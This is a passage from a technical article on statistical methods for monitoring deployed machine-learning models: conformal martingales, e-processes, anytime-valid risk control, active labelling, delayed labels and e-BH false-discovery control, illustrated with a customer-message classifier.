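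ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages within a window of adjustable length, did better than PITMonitor on every measure reported for both. It had false alarms in 0.9% of streams, detected 99.1% of changes, and took an average of 27, 27 and 115 examples to do so. By contrast, four of the seven older detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams with their default settings. But ADWIN has no lifetime guarantee, and its 0.9% applies only to quiet periods of 2,500 examples, so PITMonitor's advantage should appear in much longer runs than the benchmark includes. Long runs are also hard for PITMonitor, because its histogram is slow to change after a long quiet period. Farran warns that the signal may fade before the evidence reaches the threshold.

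### When ordinary data keep triggering the alarm

All these guarantees require p-values that are independent and uniform as long as nothing has changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a conformal martingale on five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. They added a filter to three pretrained forecasting models to correct the forecasts as new data arrived. The martingale monitored the filter's errors with α = 0.05, and an alarm made the filter adapt faster.

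The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 runs on data with no added contamination. If the errors had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs with any alarm would have been at most about 7. The 135 runs reuse the same five streams, so they are not independent failures, and real streams may contain genuine changes. But the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores, which shows that its code was not the cause. Restarted e-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

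The alarms made the forecasts worse. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the filter in its fast-adapting state, and with one forecasting model its squared error peaked at about 12 times the level without the monitor. In all six runs with the other two models, the errors grew past the limit at which the experiment stopped. Han and Qu traced this mainly to one part of the response to an alarm, which reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. When they delayed the feedback by 96 steps, as a real system would have to, the runaway errors disappeared, but the forecasts were still worse than without the monitor.

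*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, explains much of the false evidence. The system issued a new forecast at every time step, and each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so two consecutive errors shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. One unusual outcome raised dozens of scores in a row, and the bets won on each score as if it were separate evidence.

They isolated this effect in a simulation in which nothing changed and the model was correct. With fresh outcomes for every forecast, a textbook conformal martingale reached its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with the 5% limit. With overlapping outcomes, it reached the threshold in 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this simulation. On the real streams, it reduced the runs with alarms from all 45 to 10 or 11, still far more than 5%.

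Forecast errors are often correlated in time even without overlap. The original models' errors, with no filter applied, also triggered alarms in all 45 runs, or in 39 when Han and colleagues continually rescaled them to recent errors. A filter that is still estimating how noisy the data are can cause alarms by itself, because its scores drift upwards as the estimate settles.

Adaptation can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, the filter adapted to it within one forecast period. An e-detector monitoring the filter's errors for 960 steps raised no alarm in any of 45 runs. The same detector applied to the unadapted model raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. Operators who update their model continually may therefore want to keep a frozen copy for monitoring.

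Overlap affects the message classifier less, since each message has its own label and staff choose the messages at random. But if Monday's messages are always harder than Friday's, high scores will still arrive in clusters. Operators can test for this by running the whole monitor on past data from a period they consider normal and counting the alarms. If there are too many alarms, operators can rank Monday's messages only against those of earlier Mondays, or treat whole weeks as the exchangeable units. Van Meer and Koning found in simulations that grouping observations into blocks reduced false alarms from correlated data.

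Another option is to drop exchangeability as the null hypothesis. The e-detectors of Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo can control the average run length without assuming that the data are independent or identically distributed. Ramdas and colleagues note that operators must then specify beforehand which distributions are acceptable and which should cause an alarm, with no overlap between the two. For the classifier, the operators could accept any error rate up to 10%, provided that the limit holds for each day's messages given everything seen before. A new mix of topics that kept the error rate within this limit would then cause no more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

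## How can a system keep its error rate under a limit as inputs arrive?

The choice of null hypothesis determines whether the classifier may act before there is strong evidence about its error rate. The alarm's null is that the error rate is at most 10%, so the classifier may keep running until the evidence shows that the rate is higher. If the null is instead that the rate is above 10%, the classifier must wait for evidence that the rate is 10% or lower before it acts.

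Both tests need labelled inputs with a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, set the two directions side by side. If the limit is θ, each labelled input multiplies the evidence by

- 1 + λ(loss − θ) in the alarm, with λ below 1/θ
- 1 + λ(θ − loss) in the test for permission, with λ at most 1/(1 − θ).

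The caps on λ keep the factors from becoming negative. Here λ multiplies the gap between the loss and the limit, so it is on a different scale from the share of wealth in the earlier examples. At θ = 0.1, the alarm's factors of 2 and 8/9 correspond to λ = 10/9.

An alarm with λ = 1 multiplies its evidence by 1.9 after an error and by 0.9 after a correct answer. If the true error rate is 30%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.3 × log 1.9 + 0.7 × log 0.9, or about 0.119, per label. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches log 20, or about 3, which takes around 25 labels. At an error rate of 12%, which is also over the limit, the logarithm falls on average, and the alarm will probably never go off.

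An alarm that has not fired therefore does not show that a system is safe. The violation may be too small for the chosen bet to detect, or there may be too few labels. After 50 labels with 4 errors, the alarm's e-process is at 0.10 and that of a permission test with λ = 0.5 is at 0.86, so the operators can reject neither null.

### Lowering the caution step by step

In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) use the permission test to make a system gradually less cautious. A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets how cautious the system is. They assume that raising β never raises the risk, and that the risk is zero at β = 1. In their image example, the system returns labels from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to β, and the loss is 1 if the true label is not among them.

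For the customer messages, suppose the classifier routes a message on its own only if it gives some label a probability above β, and staff route the rest. The loss is 1 if the classifier routes a message wrongly, and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, staff route everything. A lower β saves them work but can only add errors. The method has four steps:

1. Start at β = 1.
2. Give every other setting its own e-process, which starts at 1 and tests the null "the risk at this setting is at least θ".
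3. For each labelled message, work out the loss that each setting would have caused, and multiply that setting's e-process by 1 + λ(θ − loss).
4. Use the lowest setting whose own e-process has reached 1/α, provided that the e-processes of all more cautious settings have reached it too.

Each label updates every e-process, because it shows what would have happened at each setting. The table gives an example with 200 labelled messages, θ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5.

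| β | Messages the classifier would have routed wrongly | e-process | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 4,745 | yes |
| 0.90 | 5 | 682 | yes |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | yes |
| 0.70 | 14 | 2.0 | no |

The operators use β = 0.80. At 0.70, the classifier would have misrouted only 7% of the messages, but 200 labels are too few to rule out a risk of 10%. The limit applies to errors as a share of *all* messages, so if the classifier routes only half of them at β = 0.80, its error rate among the messages it routes is twice the risk.

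With probability at least 1 − α, every setting that the operators ever use has a risk of at most θ. The proof is short:

1. At a setting with risk ρ ≥ θ, the expected factor is 1 + λ(θ − ρ), which is at most 1, so the e-process is a test supermartingale. (The proof that Xu and colleagues give has this inequality the wrong way round in one line, an evident misprint.)
2. Let b be the most cautious setting whose risk is above θ. Since more caution never raises the risk, all other unsafe settings lie below b.
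3. The operators can use b, or anything below it, only after the e-process of b has reached 1/α.
4. The null is true at b, so by Ville's inequality this ever happens with probability at most α.

The number of settings does not matter, because the operators cannot reach any unsafe setting without a false rejection at b. Xu and colleagues let β vary continuously and define the setting in use at time t as the smallest β such that Mₜ(β′) ≥ 1/α for every β′ > β. Operators with a finite list of settings could end up one step too low under that definition, so they need the stricter rule in step 4, which also tests the chosen setting itself.

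Timans and colleagues also run one e-process per setting, but they use each one as an alarm and keep every setting that no alarm has rejected. They warn that choosing one of the remaining settings carries no guarantee. An unsafe setting remains until the evidence against it is strong enough to reject it.

### How many labels a permission takes

At θ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each label without an error multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each error multiplies it by 0.55. Without errors, the evidence reaches 20 after 62 labels. Each error cancels the gain from about 12 correct answers. At the largest permitted λ, 10/9, the evidence reaches 20 after only 29 error-free labels, but a single error reduces it to 0, and it can never reach 20 after that.

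The best λ depends on the true risk, which the operators can estimate from earlier labels. The table shows roughly how many labels it takes for the evidence to reach 20.

| True risk at the setting | Best λ | Labels with the best λ | Labels with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11 | 29 | 62 |
| 2% | 0.89 | 58 | 84 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 179 | 182 |
| 8% | 0.22 | 1,260 | usually never |
| 9% | 0.11 | 5,230 | usually never |

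At 50 labels a day, a setting with a 5% risk would pass in about four days, and one with a 9% risk would take about 15 weeks.

A simpler method with the same guarantee does without e-processes for individual settings. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, choose the boldest setting whose observed average loss is at most θ minus a safety margin. A formula gives the margin for every number of labels n, and it shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n). They prove that no margin that shrinks faster can keep the risk under the limit at all times. For θ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of ever exceeding it, their formula and the betting test with λ = 0.5 allow the following numbers of errors:

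| Labels | Errors allowed, betting with λ = 0.5 | Errors allowed, safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 749 | 880 |

The safety margin permits no settings before the 66th label and is stricter than the bet for some time afterwards. In the long run, it permits settings with a risk just under 10%, while a bet with a fixed λ of 0.5 permits only those with a risk up to about 7.5%. A bet that adapts to the observed losses avoids this restriction. Hultberg and colleagues point out that the analysis of the betting method does not explicitly show how fast its risk approaches the limit.

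### Choosing which inputs to label

Staff in the running example pick messages to label at random, but they learn little from many of those labels. Xu and colleagues also let the operators look at each input x and choose the probability q(x) of labelling it, which must stay above some positive minimum. An unlabelled input then counts as a loss of 0, and a labelled one as its loss divided by q(x). For example, a labelled error that had a 1 in 5 chance of being labelled counts as 5 errors, because on average four similar errors go unlabelled for each one labelled. The weighted loss has the same expected value as the true loss, so the e-process remains valid.

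The operators must bet less when the weights are large. If they label each message with probability 0.1, an error counts as 10, and the largest permitted λ falls from 1.11 to about 0.10. Without errors, the evidence then reaches 20 after 299 messages, about 30 of them labelled, compared with 29 when they labelled every message. Random labelling therefore spreads about the same number of labels over more messages.

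Operators can use fewer labels by labelling the uncertain cases more often. Xu and colleagues show that, for a fixed average labelling rate and under their approximation to the growth of the evidence, the probability q(x) of labelling input x should be proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given x. If the chance of an error is r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)). Suppose half the messages are easy, with a 2% chance of an error, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If the operators can label 30% of all messages, they should label 19% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones.

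A prediction r̂ of the loss, which can come from the classifier's own probabilities, reduces the noise further. Every input counts as its predicted loss, and a label, when there is one, corrects the prediction:

counted loss = r̂ + (loss − r̂)/q if labelled, and r̂ if not.

With r̂ = 0.02 and q = 0.2, an unlabelled message counts as 0.02, one labelled correct as −0.08 and one labelled an error as 4.92. The corrections keep the average right even if the prediction is wrong, so the evidence stays valid but builds up more slowly when predictions are bad.

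Xu and colleagues tested four labelling policies with θ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a budget of 30%. Two baselines labelled either everything or a random 30%. A "pretrain" policy took r̂ and q from the model's probabilities, and a "learned" policy kept updating both by regression on the new labels. They ran 100 simulated trials with 2,500 labels each, and further trials with 3,000 labels each on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In both experiments, the pretrain and learned policies reached bolder settings than the baselines for the same number of labels. All four policies kept the share of trials with an unsafe setting below 5%. On ImageNet the pretrain and learned policies performed almost identically, so updating r̂ and q on new labels added little.

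### What drift does to a permission

The guarantee of Xu and colleagues assumes that the input-label pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the distribution can change, rejecting the null "the risk has been at least θ all along" shows only that the risk was below θ at *some* time. A classifier permitted to act in March may therefore exceed the limit after a price rise in April. An alarm avoids this problem because rejecting its null, "the risk has been at most θ all along", shows that the risk was above θ at some time, which is what an alarm should detect. Timans and colleagues show that the alarm's guarantee against false alarms holds under any kind of drift.

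The permission test may also be slow to withdraw a permission. Suppose a setting has had a risk of 1% over 1,000 labels, and the risk then jumps to 30%. With λ = 0.5, the e-process takes about 270 more labels to fall below 20. A restarted alarm such as CUSUM, with λ = 1 and a threshold of 10,000, would typically go off after about 80. Operators who expect drift therefore need an alarm alongside the permission test, and a rule for returning to a more cautious setting when the alarm goes off.

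If the operators know how the distribution has changed, they can keep the permission valid by reweighting the old data. Hultberg and colleagues extend their safety margin to this case. But the operators need to know how much more or less common each kind of labelled example has become, and a company rarely knows this about next month's messages.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

The exchangeability tests of the previous section react to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that raises an alarm only if the risk has increased by more than a tolerance that the user picks. The test's null hypothesis is that the risk after deployment is at most the risk before deployment plus this tolerance.

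Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor compares two bounds:

1. From labelled data held back before deployment, compute an upper bound on the original risk that fails with probability at most δ₁.
2. As new labels arrive, compute a lower bound on the current risk. The chance that it is *ever* too high is at most δ₂.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

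The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. In one simulation with 1,000 held-back examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed risk. With an observed error rate of 10%, a similar margin and a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound would have to exceed 17.5% to trigger the alarm. A classifier whose error rate settled at 16% might never trigger it, although it would probably have exceeded the tolerance. Operators with a fixed limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%, can use that limit directly and avoid the extra margin.

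When the data drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, which is the average risk since deployment. They use an empirical-Bernstein lower bound, which stays valid when the mean changes over time. The betting e-process does not work for the null hypothesis that the running risk is within the limit. With a limit of 10%, for example, the running risk can be below the limit while the current risk is 30%, and a bet on errors then has a positive expected profit even though the null is true.

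One null can be false while the other is still true for the same system. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 messages and then rises to 15%, the null "never above 10%" becomes false as soon as the rate rises, but the running average stays at or below 10% for another 1,000 messages. A company that cares about its total number of errors may prefer to monitor the running risk, but one that has to protect each day's customers should monitor the current risk.

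In experiments on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed a network images with several kinds of distortion and tested for an error increase of 10%. Only shifted digits consistently triggered the alarm, although they looked the least damaged to people. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised the miss rate of prediction sets above the tolerance of 5%.

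Timans and colleagues tested their alarm on satellite images of land use. They trained a classifier on 11 years of images and monitored the miss rate of its prediction sets over the next five years, with a limit of 10%. Comparing the running average directly with the limit raised alarms too early. Among the methods that control false alarms, the betting e-process had the shortest delays. They set λ to (m − θ)/(s² + (m − θ)²), where m and s² are the mean and variance of past losses, and kept it between 0 and 1/(2θ).

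*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that is shorter for larger increases in risk. As with the drift monitors, the delay bound from Timans and colleagues is larger when the change happens later.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A second model can judge every output cheaply, but its judgements may be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small random sample of human labels to remove this bias. For each batch, they estimate the risk as

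human error rate + η × (model's error rate on the unlabelled inputs − model's error rate on the labelled inputs).

Suppose staff check 20 of 100 messages and find 3 errors, or 15%. The second model flags 5 of the same 20 messages as errors, or 25%, and 16 of the other 80, or 20%. This difference suggests that the checked messages are harder than the rest, so the estimate is adjusted downward. With η = 1, it is 15% + (20% − 25%) = 10%.

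The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, because the model's bias affects both of its error rates equally. A good model reduces the noise, and the weight η determines how much the estimate depends on the model. The operators must choose η using only earlier batches. Zhang and colleagues then compute a lower bound on the running risk and compare it with a threshold, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

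The gain in speed was modest in their experiments, which used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm:

| Task | Limit exceeded at step | Alarm, labels and predictions | Alarm, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Question answering by a language model | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. In the question-answering task, better judges led to earlier alarms, with the average alarm at step 509 for the weakest judge and step 450 for the strongest.

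GLIDE, a Python library, implements this method. Its *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates a customer assistant that has 100 conversations a week for 50 weeks. A person reviews 20 of each week's conversations, and the limit for the rate of invented answers is 30%. While the true rate stayed at 28%, separate weekly confidence intervals gave false alarms in four weeks, and GLIDE's monitor gave none.

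In another run, the true rate began to rise after week 15. It passed 30% in week 18, and the true running average passed 30% in week 25, but the alarm came only in week 38, when the weekly rate was about 55%. The permitted false-alarm probability was 30%, and a stricter monitor would have taken longer. GLIDE's *Monitors* attributes such delays to the long stable history in the running average and suggests averaging over recent batches only.

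The method in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) needs human labels only occasionally, whereas GLIDE and the method of Zhang and colleagues need some fresh ones in every batch. For an unlabelled input, it computes a prediction set for the missing outcome, takes the member of the set that gives the least evidence against the null, and subtracts a penalty for the chance that the set misses the truth. In a test on forest data, this rejected a false null much faster than using the occasional labels alone. But the penalty depends on how often the sets miss the truth, so if drift raises that rate unnoticed, the penalty is too small and the evidence is no longer valid.

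Operators who need only one estimate from a single batch of labels do not need these sequential methods. The method in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) divides the inputs into groups and samples the more informative ones more often, which gives a more precise estimate for the same number of labels. The estimate has no guarantee for repeated checks.

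### Late and missing labels

A monitor can detect an error only when the label arrives. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a simple detector that has no anytime guarantee and triggers when a classifier's precision falls by more than 5%. With instant labels, it triggered soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not trigger during the simulated period.

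Until the true labels arrive, operators often rely on substitutes such as the model's own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that estimates based on confidence typically overstate performance when the relation between inputs and labels changes, which is when operators most need reliable estimates.

Delayed labels invalidate an e-process if errors and correct answers arrive at different speeds. Delay alone does not invalidate it, because the operators can multiply in each factor when its label arrives. Suppose customers report wrongly routed messages within a day, while staff take a week to confirm the correct ones. A healthy classifier makes about five errors in its first 50 messages. If those five labels arrive first, each one doubles the alarm's evidence, bringing it to 32. In a permission test, the problem occurs when correct answers arrive first.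 The operators can prevent both problems by processing labels in the order of the messages or by waiting until a whole batch is complete.

Some labels never arrive. A lender, for example, learns whether a loan is repaid only if it approves the loan. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that any performance figure computed only from verified cases carries the bias of the policy that selected them. If the operators check a random share of the remaining cases, they can correct this bias with the weights used in active labelling.

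Without known probabilities, operators can set a deadline for labels and make a worst-case assumption about any that are still missing. A permission test stays valid if it counts missing labels as errors, and an alarm stays valid if it counts them as correct. These assumptions weaken both tests. If 4% of the sampled labels are missing and the true error rate is 3%, the apparent error rate in the permission test can be as high as 7%. Once 10% of the labels are missing, the test may never permit anything at a limit of 10%.

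## How can many models or failure types be monitored together?

Suppose the company runs ten versions of its classifier, one per country. Each version has its own e-process, which tests the null hypothesis that the version's error rate is at most 10%. If the operators flag a version whenever its e-process reaches 10, each healthy version has up to a 10% chance of a false flag. If all ten versions are healthy and independent, the chance of at least one false flag can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

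Raising the threshold to 100 would bring that chance back to 10% by the union bound, but detecting faulty versions would then take many more labels. If a false flag takes only an afternoon to investigate, the operators may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false, where the share counts as 0 if there are no flags.

Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, give a method that limits this rate at every stopping time. They designed it for scientific experiments, such as a search for effective drugs among several candidates. They do not discuss deployed models, so the classifier versions here only illustrate their method.

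### Choosing what to label and weighing the evidence

A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in a bandit problem someone repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. Here each arm is a source of data with its own null hypothesis, such as a drug, a classifier version or a type of failure. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. An exploration rule looks at all results so far and chooses which arms to sample next.
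2. The new results update the e-processes of those arms.
3. A testing rule turns the current e-values of all arms into a set of flagged arms.
4. The operators stop and report this set, or return to step 1.

The guarantee depends only on valid e-processes and the testing rule in step 3, so any exploration rule based on past data will work. For example, Xu, Wang and Ramdas suggest always sampling the unflagged arm with the largest e-value.

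A good exploration rule can save many labels. If one version has an error rate of 30% and its alarm uses a bet of λ = 1, its e-process takes about 39 labels to reach 100. Staff who divided their labels equally among ten versions would need about 390 labels in total.

A single sample may also give evidence about several arms. If the arms are failure types, one checked message can count for or against each of them, and the results for different types may depend on each other in any way.

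### Why p-values need a correction

The usual way to limit the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), published in 1995. It sorts K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the jth p-value is at most jα/K, and rejects the nulls with the j smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

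Adaptive sampling can create other kinds of dependence, even between versions whose errors are unrelated. If staff keep labelling version A while its evidence is rising, few labels remain for version B. A small p-value for A then tends to come with a p-value near 1 for B. Sampling the versions equally doesn't remove this dependence if staff decide when to stop based on the results.

Two true nulls show how dependence can break BH. At α = 0.1, BH rejects something if either p-value is at most 0.05 or both are at most 0.1. Suppose that

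- with probability 0.05, the first p-value is below 0.05 and the second is above 0.1
- with probability 0.05, it is the other way round
- with probability 0.05, both lie between 0.05 and 0.1
- otherwise, both are above 0.1.

Each p-value can be valid by itself, since it is at most 0.05 with probability 0.05 and at most 0.1 with probability 0.1. But BH makes a false rejection 15% of the time. The corresponding e-values, 20 and 10, could not occur with these probabilities, because each e-value would average at least 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and an e-value may average at most 1.

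In 2018, Kevin Jamieson and Lalit Jain studied this bandit problem using BH with anytime-valid p-values at a corrected level. They considered the lowest p-value that each arm would ever reach. If the arms' data are independent, so are these lowest values, however the operators sample. The nulls that BH rejects at the stopping time would also pass its threshold with these lowest values, but they need not be the largest set that would. For such sets, the false discovery rate can be as high as α(1 + log(1/α)). They therefore had to run BH at a level of about α/log(16/α), which is 0.020 for α = 0.1.

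Xu, Wang and Ramdas tightened this correction slightly. The table shows the level at which BH must run to guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 0.1.

| Situation | 10 arms | 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data, fixed sampling and stopping | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independent data, adaptive sampling or stopping | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Data with any dependence | 0.034 | 0.013 |

The last row divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, a correction that Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001.

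### The e-BH procedure

The e-value version of BH, called e-BH, runs at level α in all three situations. It sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest j for which the jth e-value is at least K/(αj), and flags the first j arms.

For ten versions at α = 0.1, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on down to 10. Suppose the four largest e-values are 60, 55, 40 and 12, and the other six versions are still at 1. The largest e-value is below its threshold of 100, but the second and third exceed theirs. The remaining seven are below theirs. Because the third is the last to reach its threshold, e-BH flags the top three versions, including the one with 60.

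The proof of the guarantee takes three steps:

1. If e-BH flags j arms, each of them has an e-value of at least K/(αj). Each flagged arm's share of the flags, 1/j, is therefore at most α/K times its e-value.
2. Adding this up over the flagged arms whose null is true, the share of false flags is at most α/K times the sum of their e-values, and hence at most α/K times the sum over *all* arms whose null is true.
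3. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1. If K₀ nulls are true, the expected share of false flags is at most αK₀/K, which is at most α.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent. An e-process is an e-value at every stopping time, so the same proof applies whenever the operators stop.

Step 1 also works for any smaller set whose members all meet the threshold for a set of that size. For example, operators may have a rule that they can flag "misses cancellations in Spanish" only after flagging "misses cancellations". They can report the largest set that obeys the rule and meets the threshold without a further correction, which p-values can need under such a restriction.

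The operators can also give some failure types more weight by multiplying each e-value by a weight fixed in advance. The ten weights must add up to at most 10. For example, a monitor for leaked personal data could get a weight of 3, and each of the other nine could get 7/9.

If the only available p-values are the reciprocals of the e-values, BH at the corrected level of 0.034 flags none of the ten versions. Other p-values for the same data may be smaller, so a fair comparison requires counting the labels each method needs.

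### How quickly the methods find faulty arms

Xu, Wang and Ramdas compared the methods on simulated normal data with variance 1. Of the K arms, either 2, about log K or about √K had a false null and a mean of 0.5, and the rest had a mean of 0. Half the methods sampled all arms equally, and the other half sampled the unflagged arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its mean. They measured how long each method took, at a level of 0.05, to find 95% of the arms with a false null.

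With equal sampling, e-BH was faster than BH, but its lead shrank as the number of arms grew. With adaptive sampling, the two were about equally fast. E-BH was also slightly faster than BH when the p-values were the reciprocals of the same e-values, which left the correction as the only difference.

In another simulation, the arms formed ten groups, and each query sampled a whole group. E-BH beat both BH with the correction for any dependence and a version of BH that kept only one result per query. The data were independent, so the correction made the first BH method stricter than necessary. But anyone using BH on all the results still needs the correction if they can't rule out dependence.

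The paper also bounds the number of samples for sub-Gaussian arms, meaning arms whose results have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Error counts qualify. For an arm with a false null, let Δᵢ be the distance between its mean and the limit. For an arm with a true null, let Δᵢ be the distance between its mean and the lowest mean among the arms with a false null. Let Δ be the smallest distance to the limit among the arms with a false null. With probability at least 1 − α, the method's true positive rate, the expected share of false nulls that it finds, stays at 1 − α or higher after a number of samples that is at most a constant times the smaller of

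- the sum over all arms of Δᵢ⁻² × (log log Δᵢ⁻² + log(K/α))
- K × Δ⁻² × log(log(Δ⁻²)/α).

Halving every distance therefore requires roughly four times as many labels. For example, if the limit is 10% and the healthy versions are close to it, finding versions with a 15% error rate takes about four times as many labels as finding versions with a 20% error rate. Jamieson and Jain's method has a bound of the same order, so the theory shows no advantage for e-BH in this setting.

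The paper gives no such bound for other kinds of data. The limit on false flags holds for any exploration rule and any valid e-processes, but the number of faulty arms found depends on both.

### Flags that disappear

A version can lose its flag when the evidence against other versions falls. If the second and third e-values drop from 55 and 40 to 45 and 30, e-BH flags nothing, although the first version's e-value is still 60.

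Operators can prevent this by freezing a version's e-value as soon as e-BH flags it. Xu, Wang and Ramdas's procedure for streaming data does this by stopping monitoring of a flagged arm. The flagged versions continue to pass their threshold, so their flags stay. The guarantee still holds because each frozen value is the value of an e-process at a stopping time.

Even with this rule, the expected *worst* share of false flags during the whole run can exceed α. If the first flag is false, the share is 100% until true flags join it. The guarantee still limits the expected worst share to α(1 + log(1/α)), or 0.33 at α = 0.1. This follows because the guarantee covers stopping as soon as the share of false flags reaches some value x, even though operators could not do this without knowing which flags are false. Under this stopping rule, the expected share is at most α, so the share ever reaches x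 with probability at most α/x. Integrating this bound over x gives the limit.

*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that e-BH can exceed its false discovery rate limit, α, if every unflagged version keeps its highest e-value so far, even though a single test can safely do this. With two versions monitored at α = 0.1, e-BH flags both if both e-values are at least 10. Suppose the e-values are 12 and 8 on Monday and 8 and 12 on Tuesday. E-BH flags nothing on either day, but it would flag both versions if each kept its peak of 12. The paper simulates two dependent e-processes that often behave this way, and over a million runs the false discovery rate was about 1.08α.

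That excess is small, and in their simulation of 200 correlated hypotheses the peaks caused no excess. A strict guarantee, however, requires shrinking each peak first, for instance with the conversion from m to √m − 1 described earlier. The third of the ten versions would then need a peak of about 1,180 instead of 33.3. Tavyrikov and colleagues call this loss of power an important drawback.

### When one monitor reveals another's future

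The framework also requires each e-process to be valid given the information from *all* the monitors. An e-process that is valid given only its own data may fail this condition. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example with two streams of fair coin tosses, in which the second stream shows each toss one step before the first does.

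In the first stream, each head multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. After one toss, someone who watches both streams already knows the first stream's next toss. They wait for it if it is a head and stop if it is a tail. The four equally likely outcomes leave the first e-process at 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5. These values average 1.25, which is more than 1, so the stopped value is not an e-value.

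The same can happen if two teams check the same messages and one team's labels arrive earlier. The reciprocal of the stopped value is still a valid p-value, so e-BH then has the same guarantee that uncorrected BH has under dependence. With ten monitors at α = 0.1, the false discovery rate could be as high as 0.29.

Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Given the inputs the operators are about to check, the new results must not depend on any monitor's earlier results. Results from the same round may depend on each other in any way. Processing all labels in message order, as recommended earlier for late labels, helps meet this condition. If the operators can't ensure it, they can shrink the peaks of all the e-processes as before, which makes them valid given any additional information.

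### Merging evidence from several monitors

Sometimes several monitors test the same null hypothesis. Suppose two teams check the same model version and get e-values of 30 and 6. If they checked separate random samples, they can multiply these to get 180. If they checked the same messages, they can only average them, which gives 18. Vovk and Wang proved that averaging, possibly mixed with the constant 1, does at least as well as any other symmetric method that is valid under arbitrary dependence.

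Xu, Wang and Ramdas combine the two rules for teams that join at different times. A new team starts from the evidence accumulated so far, and the procedure averages over the teams. For example, a second team might join when the version's e-value is 4. If the first team's e-value then rises to 10 and the second team's own e-process reaches 3, the merged e-value is the average of 10 and 4 × 3, which is 11. They imagine a journal that merges e-values from different research groups this way to limit the share of false results it publishes.

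The average can also be used to test the joint null that all ten versions are healthy. The ten e-values in the example average 17.3, which exceeds 10, so the operators can reject this null at α = 0.1. They cannot identify which version is faulty from this result alone.

### More flags by testing every group

Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, use such joint tests to improve e-BH. Their method, closed e-BH, considers every possible group of versions and takes the group's average e-value as evidence against "all versions in this group are healthy". The operators may flag a set of versions if every group satisfies

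average e-value of the group ≥ (share of the flagged versions that belong to the group) / α.

One of these groups contains exactly the healthy versions, though nobody knows which one. For that group, the share in the formula is the share of flags that are false. This share is at most α times an e-value, so its expected value is at most α. Xu, Solari and colleagues also prove the converse, that every method controlling the false discovery rate is a special case of this principle, with a suitable e-value for each group.

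In the example, closed e-BH also flags the fourth version, whose e-value is only 12. The hardest condition to meet is for the group containing this version and the six whose e-values are still 1. One of the four flagged versions is in this group, so the group's average e-value must be at least 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The average is 18/7, or about 2.57.

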